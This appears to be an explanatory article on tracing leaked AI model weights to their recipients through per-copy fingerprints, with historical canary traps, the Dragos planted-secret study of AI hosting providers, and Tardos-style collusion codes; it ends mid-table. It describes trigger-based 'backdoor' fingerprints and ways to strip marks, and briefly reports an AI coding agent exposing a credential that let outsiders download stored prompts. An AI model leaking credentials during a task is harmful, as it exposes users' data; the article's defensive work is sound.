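# Traitor tracing for model weights: per-recipient fingerprints that identify who leaked a copy

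## What it takes to trace a leaked model to its recipient

Traitor tracing for model weights identifies who leaked an AI model. The developer gives each recipient a slightly different copy, records who received which, and checks any leaked copy against that record. The recipients are outsiders who get the model in confidence, such as a licensee that runs it on its own machines, a partner with early access, an academic group, or an auditor. Film studios and offices with secrets to protect were marking copies long before language models existed.

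### Weights, and why nobody can take back a leak

A neural network is made of simple, connected computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. The weights are then stored in a set of files, which hold billions of numbers for a large language model. Anyone with the files and suitable software can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without asking the developer. Copying the files costs almost nothing, whereas developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

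A leak cannot be undone. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a file on request, which stops many casual users. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a determined person can still get the model if somebody has stored it locally or posted it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that once weights are public, developers can no longer monitor who runs the model or trace a particular misuse back to its source. That paper discusses deliberate public releases, but the same is true of leaked weights.

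The same international report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Traitor tracing addresses leaks by people who had the weights legitimately, and at least one such leak has been reported. The model known as Miqu appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) attributes the leak to an employee of a company to which the French developer Mistral had given early access.

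Suppose a developer sends the same model file to forty partners, and a month later the file appears on a public site. The developer can confirm that the model is its own by computing a checksum (a short number derived from the whole file) and seeing that it matches. But the match doesn't show which partner leaked the file, because all forty copies have the same checksum. They also share every quirk of behaviour that training left in the model. To trace a leak, the developer has to make each copy different before sending it.

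### Whose model, which copy, which person

Three questions about a leaked file are easy to confuse: whose model it is, which issued copy it came from, and which person released it.

An ownership watermark, a mark that all copies share, is enough to show whose model it is. A close study of the weights can also show this, since a model retrained from another usually still resembles it. Neither method identifies which recipient's copy leaked. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing scheme for jointly trained models, treats ownership and recipient identification as separate capabilities and notes that tracing a recipient also requires an identifier for each copy. A recipient fingerprint is such an identifier, which the developer deliberately places in one recipient's copy and in no other.

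Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the company or laboratory that received the copy. The person who leaked it may have been an employee, a contractor, or an intruder who broke into the recipient's server. If Mistral had put a different mark in each early-access copy, it could have identified the customer whose copy leaked, but finding the employee responsible would have required that customer's access logs or a confession.

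Developers can also use delivery identifiers, which are easier to collect. These are records of how a copy was delivered, such as a personal download link or an entry in a server log. They are useful when the leaker passes on the link itself, or when only a few recipients had downloaded the file by the day it leaked. Unlike a mark in the weights, a delivery identifier isn't copied with the model, so someone who downloads the model, renames the files and uploads them elsewhere leaves it behind without trying.

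### What "fingerprint" means

Papers in this field use the word "fingerprint" in different senses. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) uses it in the sense above, for a string of bits that the owner assigns to one user and embeds in that user's copy. Many recent papers use it for nearly the opposite. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a fingerprint as an inherent characteristic of a model that nobody added deliberately, and calls every deliberately embedded signal a watermark. Xu and colleagues put both under "model fingerprinting" and separate them into intrinsic and invasive kinds.

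The names of individual techniques are also inconsistent. One common method trains a model to give a prearranged answer to a chosen input, called a trigger. Liu and colleagues observe that one paper calls this "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls it "backdoor watermarking". *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) embeds a unique mark for each recipient and calls it a watermark, explaining in a footnote that the traditional name was fingerprint.

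From here on, "fingerprint" means a recipient fingerprint, which is added deliberately and differs in every copy. Inherent traits can show that one model descends from another, but they cannot distinguish two copies of the same model issued to different recipients.

### From codeword to accusation

Tracing takes six steps, and the developer has to complete the first three before anything leaks.

1. Assign a codeword. This is a string of symbols, usually bits, and no two recipients get the same one.
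2. Embed it. Training leaves a great deal of freedom in the exact values of the weights, and the mark goes into that slack. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, explain that developers do not simply overwrite weights by hand, because the effect on performance would be hard to predict. In DeepMarks the owner instead retrains the model briefly with an extra term in the training objective. The term pulls certain weights towards values from which a secret key recovers the codeword, while the ordinary objective keeps the model accurate.
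3. Record who received it. A codeword is only a string of bits, and without a trustworthy entry linking it to a recipient, a flawless reading names nobody.
4. Obtain the suspect model. Sometimes this means downloading a file from a public site. Sometimes all the developer can get is an account on a service that seems to be running the model.
5. Read the mark, from the weights or from the model's answers.
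6. Decide whether to accuse. Readings are often imperfect, so this step calls for a rule that the developer fixed in advance. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues give every recipient a suspicion score, which rises when the suspect model's answer to a trigger matches that recipient's codeword and falls when it does not. They accuse only above a threshold that keeps the chance of accusing an innocent recipient under a chosen limit.

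The methods available in step 5 depend on what the developer obtains in step 4. White-box reading requires the file, because it extracts the fingerprint from the weights or from the activity inside the network. Black-box reading uses only the model's answers to chosen queries. Li and colleagues note that black-box marks can carry less information, and these marks are also harder to embed without damaging the model, because they work by changing what it does.

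Whether white-box or black-box reading matters more depends on the leak. If someone posts the weights publicly, the developer has the file, so white-box reading is the natural choice. If a competitor runs the model behind a paid service, the developer sees only its answers. For such cases, some designs add an ownership watermark that anyone can check by querying the model. Proof of ownership might then persuade someone, perhaps a court, to open up the weights for white-box reading. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues object that a developer cannot count on getting that access, which seems right.

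### What a usable fingerprint has to do

Researchers broadly agree on the requirements and disagree on what to call them.

| Requirement | What it means for a recipient's copy | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | The copy works as well as the unmarked model | fidelity, harmlessness |
| Survival of ordinary changes | The mark outlasts fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation | robustness |
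| Survival of attack | The mark outlasts deliberate removal, including collusion | security, robustness |
| Concealment | A recipient cannot find the mark | stealthiness, security |
| Detection | The developer finds the mark when it is there | reliability, effectiveness |
| Few false accusations | The reading almost never names an innocent recipient | integrity, reliability |
| Room | There are enough distinct codewords for everyone | capacity, scalability |
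| Low cost | Marking and reading add little computation | efficiency |

"Reliability" appears in two rows because Chen and colleagues use the word to mean identifying leakers, while Xu and colleagues use it largely to mean avoiding false accusations. These aims conflict, since a developer who demands stronger evidence before accusing anyone will miss more leakers.

Capacity, model quality and robustness also trade off against each other. The simplest way to make a mark robust is to spread it over many weights, but Li and colleagues point out that this quickly uses up the space for a longer message. Capacity is still the smallest concern for a short codeword. Li and colleagues reproduce results for an early marking method by Uchida and colleagues, in which a single layer of a small image classifier held 4,096 bits with no reading errors. The classifier's error rate was 8.60 per cent with the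 mark and 8.04 per cent without it.

Making a mark that survives changes to the model is harder. Honest recipients routinely fine-tune models (train them further for a new task), prune them (set the smallest weights to zero) and quantise them (store the weights at lower precision to save memory). A mark that only a determined attacker could damage would be quite good, but one that vanishes when an ordinary user shrinks the model to fit on a cheaper machine is close to useless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it an open problem to make both marks in weights and identifying behaviours more resistant to modification.

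Two or more recipients can also collude, combining their copies into one that points to none of them. The easiest way is to average the weights. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried this on an image classifier after giving each of twenty participants different triggers. Averaging two copies kept the accuracy high but destroyed most of the triggers' effect. The attack needs no training data and hardly any computing power, and one dishonest participant can carry it out alone by signing up under two names. Designers of countermeasures tend to make modest claims. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a scheme for marking each user's copy of a language model, claims resistance only against a limited group of colluders.

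### Ten bits and a thousand recipients

A small example shows why tracing schemes are designed around collusion. Ten bits can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different strings, so a developer with 1,000 recipients might number them from 0 to 999 and use each number, written in binary, as that recipient's codeword. The developer picks ten secret places in the weights and, in each recipient's copy, nudges the value at each place slightly up for a 1 or down for a 0.

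A recipient acting alone cannot tell ten marked weights from billions of unmarked ones, because the nudged values look like any others and the recipient has nothing to compare the copy to.

If recipients 421 and 305 meet and subtract one file from the other, the result is zero everywhere except at the places where their bits differ, which are the third, sixth and eighth.

| Copy | Codeword |
|---|---|
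| Recipient 421 | 0110100101 |
| Recipient 305 | 0100110001 |
| A mixture of the two | 0100100101 |

The pair cannot see the seven places where their bits agree. If they can only choose, at each place, between the symbols they received (researchers call this the marking assumption), those seven bits pass unchanged into whatever they release. They can set the other three bits, which allows 2³ = 8 combinations. Two of these are their own codewords, which they will avoid. The remaining six are 289, 293, 309, 417, 433 and 437, and each belongs to another recipient. The mixture in the table reads as 293, so a developer who simply looks up the string will accuse an innocent recipient.

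This pair is typical. Two codewords picked at random differ in about five places, which gives 32 combinations to choose from. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes the same problem in audio, where averaging several users' marked recordings can produce the identifier of a user who took no part.

Part of the problem is that 1,000 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings are assigned to recipients. One misread bit will therefore nearly always point to another recipient, and ten bits read from an unrelated model would match a recipient about 98% of the time. Longer codewords fix this. With forty random bits each, a thousand recipients use only about one in a billion possible strings, so a stray reading will almost certainly match nobody.

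Random codewords are less effective against colluders. Two recipients with random forty-bit codewords differ in about twenty places, and if they take half of those bits from each copy, the mixture agrees with each of their codewords in about thirty places. Among the 998 innocent recipients, about one should match it at least that well by chance. The developer can no longer simply look up the codeword and has to compare how closely each recipient's codeword matches. A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords and a tracing rule designed together so that the developer can still identify at least one colluder.

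## Marked documents, film copies and other early leak traps

The canary trap is the simplest way to trace a leak and needs no codes. Someone with a secret document gives each suspect a slightly different wording and records who received which. If a newspaper prints a sentence that occurs in only one version, the record shows whose copy leaked. In the related barium meal test, named after the liquid that patients swallow before an X-ray of the gut, the investigator gives one suspect a distinctive piece of information and watches where it turns up. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, described this test in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987).

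### One wording per suspect

The name "canary trap" comes from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games* (1987), in which a CIA analyst writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a report and gives each of 96 numbered copies its own combination. He makes the summaries lurid so that reporters will quote them word for word. Quotations from two paragraphs can distinguish 6² = 36 combinations, which narrows the 96 copies to about three. A third paragraph raises the number to 216, enough to identify one copy if the analyst assigned the combinations carefully.

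Elon Musk has told a similar story about Tesla. He wrote on Twitter in 2022 that the company had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, so that the gaps encoded a binary number. His own account is the only evidence for the story. The method needs little text, since ten gaps are enough to number 1,024 employees, but the mark is lost if someone retypes the email or a web page displays two spaces as one.

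In the 1990s, Jack Brassil and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories tested a sturdier version for paper. They moved lines of text up or down by about a three-hundredth of an inch, too little for a reader to notice, and could still recover the recipient's codeword from a photocopy. Retyping the page removes this mark too. A mark in the wording survives retyping but can be lost when a journalist paraphrases the text.

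The best-documented recent trap is a barium meal set by Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney. In 2019 she suspected that a follower of her private Instagram account was passing stories to *The Sun*. She hid her posts from every account except Rebekah Vardy's and posted invented stories, including one about a flooded basement. When the stories appeared in the newspaper, she announced publicly that the leaks came from Vardy's account. Vardy sued for libel and lost in the High Court in July 2022.

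The invented stories could point only to Vardy's account, so the court relied on other evidence, including messages between Vardy and her agent, to connect Vardy herself with the leaks. The judge found it likely that the agent had passed the information to the newspaper, and that Vardy had known of this and condoned it.

### The tapes sent to Carmine Caridi

Film studios face the same problem every winter, when they send "screeners" (home-viewing copies of films, some still in cinemas) to Academy Award voters. In autumn 2003 the studios' trade association banned screeners because too many were reaching pirates. After protests, the association let studios send videotapes to Academy members who signed a promise not to pass them on. Each tape carried a hidden code that the studio could match to one member.

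In January 2004 a copy of the comedy *Something's Gotta Give* appeared on the internet. Its code matched a tape sent to Carmine Caridi, an actor with roles in the second and third *Godfather* films. The code correctly identified the tape's recipient, but Caridi had not made the copies. He told the FBI that for several years he had been sending his screeners to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance in Illinois whom he believed to be a film enthusiast, and that he had received no money. Agents arrested Sprague that month, and he admitted copying the tapes. The code could not show whether Sprague or someone who got a copy from him put the film online.

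Both men faced sanctions, for different acts:

- The Academy expelled Caridi in February 2004. He is the first member it is known to have expelled.
- Warner Bros. sued Caridi over two other films, *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River*. He did not defend the case, and a federal court in California ordered him to pay $300,000, the statutory maximum of $150,000 for each film.
- Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement and died in custody in February 2005, before his sentencing.

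The mark worked, but it led investigators to Caridi, who was not the final distributor. Blaming him was fair because he had broken his promise to keep the tapes to himself, but the code would have been the same if a burglar had stolen them. The tracing succeeded because investigators treated Caridi's name as a lead and followed it to Sprague through an interview.

### Two versions of every segment

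Marking each copy individually was affordable when the copies went to several thousand Academy members. A streaming service with millions of subscribers cannot prepare a separate copy of a film for each one, so it assembles marked copies from parts it made in advance.

Streaming services already cut video into segments a few seconds long. To mark a film, the service prepares two versions of each segment, A and B, which look the same to a viewer but carry different faint patterns. When a subscriber presses play, the service assigns the session a binary codeword, and its servers send version A of a segment for each 0 and version B for each 1. Preparing and storing a marked film costs roughly twice as much as an unmarked one, however many people watch it.

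Take 20 segments. Each one can be A or B, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, enough to give each of a million viewers a different one. At six seconds a segment, the whole codeword fits into two minutes of film. Viewer number 700,000, written in binary, receives this sequence:

BABABABABBBAABBAAAAA

If a recording of the film turns up on a pirate site, the service compares each segment with its own A and B versions, converts the resulting sequence of letters back into a number and looks up the session. The pattern is part of the picture, so it stays in the recording even if the pirate removes all file names and account details.

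But a million viewers use nearly all the available sequences, so, as in the earlier ten-bit example, a single misread letter can point to the wrong person. If the service misreads the last segment as B, it gets 700,001, which is another subscriber's number. The service can guard against such errors by using more of the film. Two hours contain 1,200 six-second segments, so it can repeat the 20-letter sequence 60 times and take a majority vote on each letter, or use a longer codeword. If two subscribers splice their recordings together, repetition isn't enough, and the service needs a collusion-resistant code.

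Like the code on Caridi's tape, the sequence identifies an account. If the leaker used a shared password or a stolen login, the service will trace the copy to the subscriber instead of the leaker.

### Two million planted secrets

In 2026 HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, ran a barium meal test on the companies that run AI models for others. An application's prompt to a model often passes through a router (a business that picks a hosting provider for each request) and sometimes through a reseller as well. Any of these companies might read or keep the prompt. Between July and November, Moore's team sent out nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reports the results.

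Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Some secrets were web links, and others were working keys to empty cloud-computing accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that logged every attempt to use the keys. No legitimate system had a reason to use the links or keys, so any use meant that somebody had read the prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that Dragos could match each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

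The team found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request from a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent. They tested some of the keys within hours, and the stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets sent to two different providers turned up on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both.

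Other leaks needed no break-in, because some resellers switched on logging and collected their customers' prompts. To find out which ones, Moore sent the same request to the same model through different resellers, changing only the secret it contained, and watched which secrets somebody later used. This is very close to issuing marked copies, since each secret identifies the reseller it went through.

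From July to October, an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links in over half of the prompts that reached its models, and in about two-thirds of the requests whose settings prohibited data collection or storage. One link gives unusually strong evidence that somebody had kept a prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, somebody posted the link in a workplace chat, and within two minutes people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on six devices. KBY Technologies reports that Dragos had shown the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have got the full link from a stored copy.

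The experiment was much better at detecting that a prompt had leaked than at locating the leak. Several companies may handle one request, and a used key shows only that somebody along the route read the request. So Moore tried to map the routes. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. The team also sent slightly broken requests. Each router wraps the next system's error message in its own and passes it back, so the errors revealed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

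The explanation of how the largest theft happened is also an inference. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker copied requests as they arrived, before the provider applied any privacy setting. That fits the evidence well, but nobody has published confirmation from the provider's own systems.

The planted secrets also could not detect a thief who read a prompt and did nothing with it, so three is a minimum for the providers that Dragos tested. It is not an estimate for the industry. As Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes, the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

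Outsiders cannot check the attributions because Dragos has not named the three breached providers. OpenRouter, a large router, said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers after its own investigations and withdrawn a no-storage label from 125 endpoints, the separate connections through which it reaches models. It did not name the three either, but it linked to incident notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names these companies as the ones removed, while Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that nobody has officially made that connection. The more cautious reading is better, because publishing an incident notice does not prove that a provider was dropped.

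According to ENTER.CO, the three companies gave different explanations for their leaks. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a password-like credential, which let an outsider download stored prompts. Phala said an attacker had taken over a server. Novita blamed a routing mistake that sent some customers' requests to the model's developer. A planted secret can show that a prompt leaked at any of these companies, but someone still has to read the server logs to find out whether an attacker or a bad setting caused it.

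### What changes when the copy is a model

Much of this carries over to model weights. The developer still needs distinct copies and a reliable list of who received each one, and a correctly read mark still traces a leak only as far as the recipient. Weights also have far more room for a mark than older media, since a large language model has billions of numbers and a two-hour film has 1,200 segments to choose from.

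Moore's alarm does not work for model weights. A thief has to try a stolen AWS key to use it, and AWS logs the attempt. He can run stolen weights on his own machine without contacting anybody, so the developer must find the leaked model before tracing it, as a studio must with a pirated film.

The streaming services' method of assembling copies from two sets of parts is harder to apply to model weights. Segment 7 of a film plays equally well after either version of segment 6, but each layer of a neural network works on the output of the layer before it. A developer who prepared two versions of every layer would have to make sure that any mixture still worked.

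The biggest difference between films and model weights is how much a leaker can change. A film pirate can compress the picture, crop it or record it off a screen, but the result must still look like the film. The studio can therefore safely put the mark in parts of the picture that the pirate has to keep. Users of a model care only about what it does, and very different weights can produce exactly the same behavior.

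A network with two internal units is enough to show this. Suppose each unit multiplies the input by a weight and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network then multiplies each unit's output by a second weight and adds the two products.

| | Input weight, unit 1 | Input weight, unit 2 | Output weight, unit 1 | Output weight, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy as issued | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
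| After swapping the units | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| After also doubling one weight and halving another | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

For an input of 1, the issued copy gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41, and the last version gives 5 × 7 + 6 × 1 = 41. The two agree for every other input as well, even though all four weights have changed. A developer who had hidden a bit in the first weight would now read the wrong number. Swapping and rescaling need no training data and almost no computing power, even in a network with thousands of units in each layer.

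A developer who still has the original can often undo this attack by matching each unit in the leaked copy to the unit it most resembles in the original, then reversing the changes. Fine-tuning is harder to undo. A pirate who damages the picture enough to destroy a film's mark has usually spoiled the film, but someone who fine-tunes a leaked model may weaken its mark by accident while making the model better suited to their needs.

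## Codes that still name a culprit when recipients combine their copies

The first codes against collusion came from pay television. A broadcaster sends the same encrypted signal to everybody, and each subscriber's decoder holds the keys that unlock it. A dishonest subscriber can copy those keys into pirate decoders and sell them. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994), which gave the field its name, proposed giving every subscriber a different set of keys, so that investigators can trace a seized pirate decoder to at least one subscriber who supplied its keys, even if several pooled theirs.

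### Tracing a key and tracing a copy

In the simplest version, the broadcaster splits a programme's master key into pieces, and a decoder needs all of them. The broadcaster encrypts each piece several times, each time under a different key, and gives each subscriber one of those keys at random. Any one of the keys decrypts the piece. A subscriber's codeword lists which key they hold for each piece. Colluders can build a working decoder by taking the key for piece 1 from one of them, the key for piece 2 from another, and so on. To trace the decoder, the broadcaster counts how many of the decoder's keys each subscriber holds and accuses the one with the most.

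To withstand five colluders among 1,000 subscribers with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the broadcaster needs 133 pieces and 20 keys for each, according to Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*. The colluders supplied all 133 keys in the pirate decoder, so at least one of them supplied 27 or more. An innocent subscriber shares about one key in twenty with the decoder, or roughly seven, and has less than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of sharing 27 or more.

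Marked content is harder to trace than keys, for two reasons. First, a film or a model still works after colluders damage its marks, whereas a pirate decoder needs a genuine key for every piece, and colluders cannot invent a key or blank it out. Second, adding keys takes less work than adding symbols. Using 20 keys for a piece requires 20 short encryptions, while using 20 symbols in a film would require the broadcaster to prepare 20 versions of every segment.

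Key tracing also cannot identify a subscriber who records the decrypted programme and passes on the recording. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* lists shared keys and shared decrypted content as separate threats. Leaked model weights are like the recording, because nobody needs a key to run them.

### Why some error is unavoidable

In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw worked out what a code can achieve for marked content. They started from the marking assumption that, as in the ten-bit example, any symbol that all the colluders' copies share appears unchanged in the leaked copy.

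Researchers disagree about what colluders can do at the positions where their copies differ. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, 2006) lists four versions of the assumption. The strictest lets colluders use only symbols they received, and the loosest lets them write any symbol or make the position unreadable. The choice makes no difference for a binary code, because colluders whose copies differ at a position already hold both a 0 and a 1 there, and the developer can count an unreadable bit as a 0. Counting unreadable bits this way is useful for model weights, because two recipients who average a weight nudged up with one nudged down get the unmarked value, which reads as neither bit.

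The assumption also requires a very robust embedding method. If fine-tuning destroys many of the bits on which the colluders agree, a collusion-resistant code will not make up for the loss.

Even when the assumption holds perfectly, no binary code can identify a colluder with certainty, and an example with three recipients is enough to prove it. Their codewords are listed below, followed by the bit that at least two of the three hold at each position.

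| | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Recipient A | 0001111 |
| Recipient B | 0110011 |
| Recipient C | 1101001 |
| Majority of the three | 0101011 |

Suppose the majority string turns up in a leaked copy. At every position at least two of the three recipients hold the majority bit, so at least one of A and B must hold it. A and B could therefore have made the string without C, and the same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. Whichever recipient the developer accuses, the accusation could be false, because the other two could have made the string themselves. The argument works for any three binary codewords, however long.

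Using more symbols partly solves this problem. Blayer and Tassa note that identifying a culprit with certainty requires more symbols than there are colluders, and Škorić and colleagues describe one such code that uses 2c² symbols against c colluders, or 50 symbols against five. These codes also need the strict version of the assumption, in which colluders can only reuse symbols they received. Weights do not fit that version well, because colluders can average two values to produce a third.

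A developer therefore has to accept two kinds of error, accusing an innocent recipient and failing to accuse any colluder. Longer codewords can make both as rare as the developer likes.

### Boneh and Shaw's staircase

Boneh and Shaw's own code arranges the codewords like a staircase. This is the version for five recipients:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
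| 1 | all 1 | all 1 | all 1 | all 1 |
| 2 | all 0 | all 1 | all 1 | all 1 |
| 3 | all 0 | all 0 | all 1 | all 1 |
| 4 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 1 |
| 5 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

Each block contains several hundred positions. Before embedding the codewords, the developer shuffles all the positions into a secret order, the same for every recipient, so recipients cannot tell where one block ends and the next begins.

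Suppose recipient 3 is innocent. Only recipient 3's bits differ between block 2 and block 3. The two blocks look identical to the other four, because recipients 1 and 2 have a 1 at every position in both blocks and recipients 4 and 5 have a 0. Because of the shuffle, the colluders cannot treat the blocks differently, so the leaked copy should contain about as many 1s in block 2 as in block 3. A large difference means that recipient 3 took part.

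The first and last blocks ensure that the developer finds a colluder. Only recipient 1 holds a 1 in block 1, so a single 1 there in the leaked copy incriminates recipient 1. Likewise, a single 0 in block 4 incriminates recipient 5, the only one who holds a 0 there. If the leaked copy contains neither, its share of 1s rises from 0% in block 1 to 100% in block 4, so it must jump between two neighboring blocks, and the location of that jump identifies a colluder.

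The drawback is that the code becomes very long as the number of recipients grows. *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, by Peikert, shelat and Smith, states that a staircase for c + 1 recipients is secure if each block has at least 2c² log(2c/ε) positions, where ε is the chance of error. With natural logarithms and an error chance of one in a million, a staircase for five recipients needs about 2,000 positions in total. A staircase for a thousand recipients needs about 43 billion, which is more than the number of weights in many language models.

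Boneh and Shaw avoided this problem by combining their code with the one for television decoders. Each recipient gets a short codeword written in a few dozen symbols, as in the key scheme, and the developer writes each symbol as a small staircase. The length grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients, but it also grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling the coalition makes the codewords about sixteen times longer.

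Peikert and colleagues showed that nobody can shorten the staircase itself by more than a constant factor. If the blocks are too short, colluders can raise the share of 1s so gradually that no single step is large enough to identify any of them.

### The binary Tardos code

In 2003 Gábor Tardos introduced a much shorter code in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*. He drew the codewords at random, with different odds at each position.

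1. Choose c, the largest number of colluders to guard against, and e, the acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. The codeword length is m = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(1/e)⌉, where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up.
2. Draw a secret bias p for each position. To do this, pick an angle r uniformly between t′ and π/2 − t′, where sin² t′ = 1/(300c), and set p = sin² r. This favours values near 0 and 1. With c = 5, nearly two positions in five have a bias below 0.1 or above 0.9.
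3. Fill in the codewords. At each position, every recipient gets a 1 with probability p and otherwise a 0, independently of everybody else.
4. When a copy leaks, read its bits and score every recipient. Positions where the leaked copy reads 0 count for nothing. Wherever it reads 1, add √((1−p)/p) to the score of each recipient who holds a 1 there, and subtract √(p/(1−p)) from the score of each recipient who holds a 0.
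5. Accuse everyone whose score exceeds the threshold Z = 20 × c × ⌈ln(1/e)⌉.

The scoring rule gives very different weights to different positions. These are the points when the leaked copy reads 1:

| Bias p | Recipient holds 1 | Recipient holds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | −9.95 |

A match on a rare symbol is stronger evidence because few recipients could have supplied it. At a bias of 0.01, about ten recipients in a thousand hold a 1. If the leaked copy has a 1 there, the marking assumption implies that at least one of those ten is a colluder. At a bias of 0.99, about 990 recipients hold a 1, so a 1 in the leaked copy is almost no evidence against any one of them.

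An innocent recipient also gains zero points on average, whatever the bias. At a bias of 0.01, for example, they have a 1% chance of gaining 9.95 points and a 99% chance of losing 0.10. Their score therefore fluctuates around zero, however the colluders built their copy.

Where the colluders all hold a 1, they have to leave it in, and they all gain points. Where they hold a mixture, they can choose which value to put in, but they do not know the bias. Putting in a 1 raises their combined score if 1 is rare at that position and lowers it if 1 is common. Tardos's distribution of biases makes these effects almost cancel, whatever mixture the colluders see. Škorić and colleagues calculate that the colluders' strategy hardly affects their expected total.

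*Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Laarhoven, 2019) stresses that the biases must stay secret. Colluders who knew them could use the common symbol wherever they had a choice and avoid the matches that count most against them. A developer therefore has to guard the list of biases as carefully as the list of recipients.

### Five colluders and a one-in-a-million error

For c = 5 and e = one in a million, the natural logarithm of 1/e is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The codeword length is then 100 × 25 × 14 = 35,000 positions, and the threshold is 20 × 5 × 14 = 1,400 points.

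An innocent recipient's score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (typical spread) of at most √35,000, or about 187, so the threshold of 1,400 is more than seven standard deviations above the average. Škorić and colleagues' formula gives the five colluders an expected total of about 11,500 points, an average of 2,300 each. All five would escape only if each scored 1,400 or less, which would require their total to be 7,000 or less.

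The length grows with c² because each colluder's expected score is proportional to m/c, while the spread of innocent scores is proportional to √m. Doubling the number of colluders halves each one's expected score, so the developer needs four times as many positions to restore the ratio of that score to the spread.

Tardos's bound on false accusations holds for coalitions of any size, so innocent recipients are still protected if more than five collude. The colluders become harder to catch, however, because their combined score stays roughly the same as the coalition grows. Twenty colluders would average under 600 points each, well below the threshold.

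Škorić and colleagues describe Tardos's proof as covering coalitions of seven or more. Blayer and Tassa's reworking shows that the protection for innocent recipients holds for two or more colluders, so with five, only the guarantee of catching someone is in doubt. The expected scores leave a wide margin, and later proofs cover small coalitions properly.

The one-in-a-million figure applies to each innocent recipient separately. With a thousand recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person is up to about one in a thousand. To bring that down to one in a million, the developer sets e to one in a billion, which raises the code length to 52,500. Guarding against more colluders lengthens the code much more than lowering e does.

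A codeword of 35,000 positions is far too long for a film. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video system at about seven bits a minute, so the codeword would need 83 hours of video. But a model with seven billion weights has 200,000 weights for each position.

### Shorter codes, and how short they can get

Tardos chose the constant 100 because it made his proof work, and other researchers soon reduced it. They found savings in three places.

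One was the demand for near-certainty of catching at least one colluder. In Tardos's version, the chance of missing every colluder is below e to the power c/4. In the example that is about three in a hundred million, a stricter standard than the one protecting innocent recipients. Blayer and Tassa argue that the standard for catching colluders should be the looser of the two, since pirates tend to leak again. Even if the developer misses them three times in four, it can expect to catch one by the fourth leak. This makes sense for films, but with model weights one leak can do all the damage, so a developer might reasonably choose a longer code.

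Tardos ignored positions where the leaked copy has a 0, but a 0 is also evidence if most recipients have a 1 there. *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes* (Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik, 2007) scores 0s and 1s in the same way, which further reduces the constant to about π², or 9.9. It also extends the code to more than two symbols, and tracing schemes for image classifiers have since adopted this version.

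The rest of the reduction came from tighter proofs. Thijs Laarhoven and Benne de Weger combined the symmetric score with Blayer and Tassa's analysis in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011). *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) puts the resulting constant below 24 for any coalition of two or more, provided that the developer accepts a chance of missing colluders at least as high as the chance of accusing an innocent recipient. With that constant, the example needs fewer than 8,300 positions instead of 35,000.

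| Result | Constant in place of 100 | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
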